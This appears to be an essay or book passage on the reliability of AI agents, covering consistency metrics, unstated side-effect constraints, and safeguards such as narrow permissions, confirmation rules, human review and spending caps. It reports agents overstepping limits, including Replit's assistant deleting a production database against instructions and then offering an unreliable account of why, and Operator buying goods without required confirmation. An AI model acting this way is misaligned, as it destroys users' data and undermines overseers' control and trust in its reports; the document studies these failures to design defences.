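A customer who asks for a refund cares little about the agent's average performance over all customers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured agents' consistency separately from their accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on every task. They took 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and work with files. The other 26 came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and were the airline tasks that had passed a check for errors.

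Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60 per cent of runs. The first always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second solves each task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. An employer can safely give the first agent the six tasks it always solves, but can't safely give the second agent any of the ten.

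Outcome consistency was low in all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. Their overall score combines consistency with how well an agent copes with small changes in its instructions and tools, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. Over two years, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

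Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at identifying which answers were wrong. An agent needs that ability to ask for help at the right time.

Reliability is only partly independent of capability, though Rabanser and colleagues describe it as independent. By their formula, an agent with an average success rate of *a* has a consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at 60 per cent accuracy and 0.81 at 95 per cent, so an agent that becomes accurate enough on a set of tasks also becomes consistent on it. In their results, two years of rising accuracy had not yet brought agents to that point.

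The overall score excludes harm, because an agent could behave well 99 per cent of the time, cause a disaster in the remaining 1 per cent, and still have a good average. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common fault was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### What a request leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues could count violations because somebody had defined the rules beforehand. Most requests come with no such list. Nobody can list everything an agent must leave undisturbed while it carries out an instruction, any more than they can list every condition an action needs to succeed. For example, someone who asks a robot to take a box across the room doesn't mention that it should avoid the cat and the vase.

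*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box. If the quickest route goes through a vase, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might then damage the wall or short-circuit a socket. When a goal mentions only one aspect of the environment, every other aspect in effect has no value to the robot. The designer actually wants the robot to move the box within the limits of common sense.

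Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing things. Such a penalty would turn the law of inertia from an assumption into a preference, in that the robot should leave every fluent as it is unless the task requires a change. But someone has to decide how to count changes, the difficulty that Fodor's fridgeons illustrate. The robot also shouldn't try to prevent changes that would happen anyway, such as a candle burning down, so Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This comparison still requires a way to measure the difference.

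Later researchers looked for methods that do not need a list of valuable objects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalised an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. A robot that breaks the vase can never again deliver it intact, so the penalty applies even though nobody listed the vase as valuable. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, had an agent infer what people care about from the state of a room when it arrives. If a vase is intact in a busy room, people have presumably been walking round it. Both methods worked in small simulated worlds, which are much less open-ended than a house.

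Language models make part of this work unnecessary because they have learned from text that people don't want their vases broken. An agent built on such a model still has to apply this knowledge while it handles the box, and the car wash test showed that a model can fail to apply a fact it has learned.

### Three kinds of failure

When an agent does damage, it is worth asking what happened to the fact that should have stopped it:

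- **The agent lacked the fact.** Waymo's cars could cope with a dark traffic light but did not know that much of the city had lost power.
- **The agent had the fact and did not apply it.** In Mouseli and Moayedi's 2026 experiment, agents with an accurate table of locked files in front of them still sometimes moved a locked file.
- **The agent took the fact into account and acted against it.** An office agent in the OSWorld 2.0 study, also from 2026, noticed that the disk was almost full and then filled it with a download.

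An agent that lacks a fact, or has it and fails to apply it, may not have seen what matters, so both failures bear on the frame problem. An agent that sees what matters and goes ahead anyway has a different fault, which better memory or search would not fix. Some 2026 incidents at AI laboratories appear to be failures of this kind, because the agents seem to have understood the limits they crossed.

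Real failures are often hard to classify. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with the AI assistant of Replit, a programming platform. He had told the assistant to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his production database, which, according to press reports, held records on more than 1,200 executives. The instruction was in the conversation, but the assistant may have failed to apply it when choosing the command, or may have taken it into account and gone ahead anyway.

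The assistant later wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of what produced the command, because a model composes such an explanation in answer to a question, and the explanation need not be accurate. The reasoning the assistant wrote before acting would be better evidence. It could also show whether the assistant had misunderstood what the command would do, in which case it lacked a fact after all.

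Rabanser and colleagues mention a similar case from the same year. A newspaper columnist told OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it had a dozen delivered for about $31. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but it didn't. Both stories became known because the people affected could publicise them, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

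### Narrow permissions

Lemkin had relied on an instruction, which protects a database only if the agent applies it. Restricting the agent's permissions protects the database even if the agent overlooks the instruction, because it cannot delete production records without permission to do so. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate development databases from production databases.

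Permissions also let a designer list the few things an agent may change and forbid the rest, since nobody can list everything it must not disturb. This is a kind of closed-world assumption about the agent's powers, which the designer can make true by enforcing it, unlike a closed-world assumption about facts.

Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, proposes giving every agent a written job description that specifies where its authority ends, what information it works from and how someone will judge its results. (The "frames" in the title come from software engineering and are unrelated to frame axioms.) After each action, the agent must check what has changed in the world. Even after a request to book a train succeeds, for example, it looks for the confirmation email. Park illustrates the method with an agent that arranges business trips and another that supervises industrial equipment.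 He presents these as a conceptual proof, and they don't show how many errors the method would prevent.

An agent with a short list of permitted actions cannot do useful things its designer did not think of. If a robot may only sort the post, it cannot open a window when the room fills with smoke. A permitted action can also have harmful side effects. R1 was allowed to pull the wagon out of the room, but this brought out the bomb that was on it.

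### Asking first

If R1 had asked "May I pull out the wagon?", a supervisor who hadn't seen the bomb would have approved. A confirmation step prevents a mistake only if the agent mentions the decisive fact or the person already knows it.

Frequent questions also use up people's attention. If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and a person needs 20 seconds to consider each request, the reviews take 100 minutes. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the person will meet one about every three days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones, and may well have stopped reading the requests by then. Many agents may also ask at once, as Waymo's cars did.

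Agents would interrupt users less if they asked only when they were likely to be wrong, but their ability to judge this had not improved on GAIA. A fixed rule, such as requiring the agent to ask before it pays, deletes or sends anything, is more dependable, because it is easier to say which actions are hard to undo than which facts are relevant. The egg purchase suggests that something other than the agent should enforce the rule. If the bank refuses the payment until the customer confirms it, the purchase will not go through unconfirmed, whatever the agent has overlooked.

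### Human review

A person can also check the finished work. In the small comparison on METR's own software, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge an attempted fix. Contractors who knew the project less well took 8 minutes, and their scores agreed much less closely. The people who can review work quickly and accurately are therefore often those who could have done it themselves.

Whether an agent saves time once its work is reviewed depends on the length of the task. Suppose a fix takes a maintainer 5 minutes and the agent gets it right half the time. Checking each attempt takes 3.5 minutes and redoing the failures adds an average of 2.5, so using the agent takes 6 minutes, longer than doing the fix by hand. If the fix takes 20 minutes, the total is 13.5, and the agent saves about a third of the time. This calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake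 and that long fixes take no longer to check than short ones. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can need substantial correction. METR expects that as agents become able to complete longer tasks, they will fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

Omissions are particularly hard to catch in review, because a tidy plan shows what the agent considered but not what it left out. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable without a person to check its work.

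When nobody can check everything an agent does, a designer can still limit the damage. Suppose a company lets an agent pay refunds of up to $50 and no more than 200 of them a day. The company can lose at most $10,000 a day through refunds, and can decide whether to accept that risk without knowing how often the agent errs or what it might overlook. Such a limit is easy to set for money but much harder for a household robot, because a robot that can reach and lift well enough to make tea can also scald somebody.
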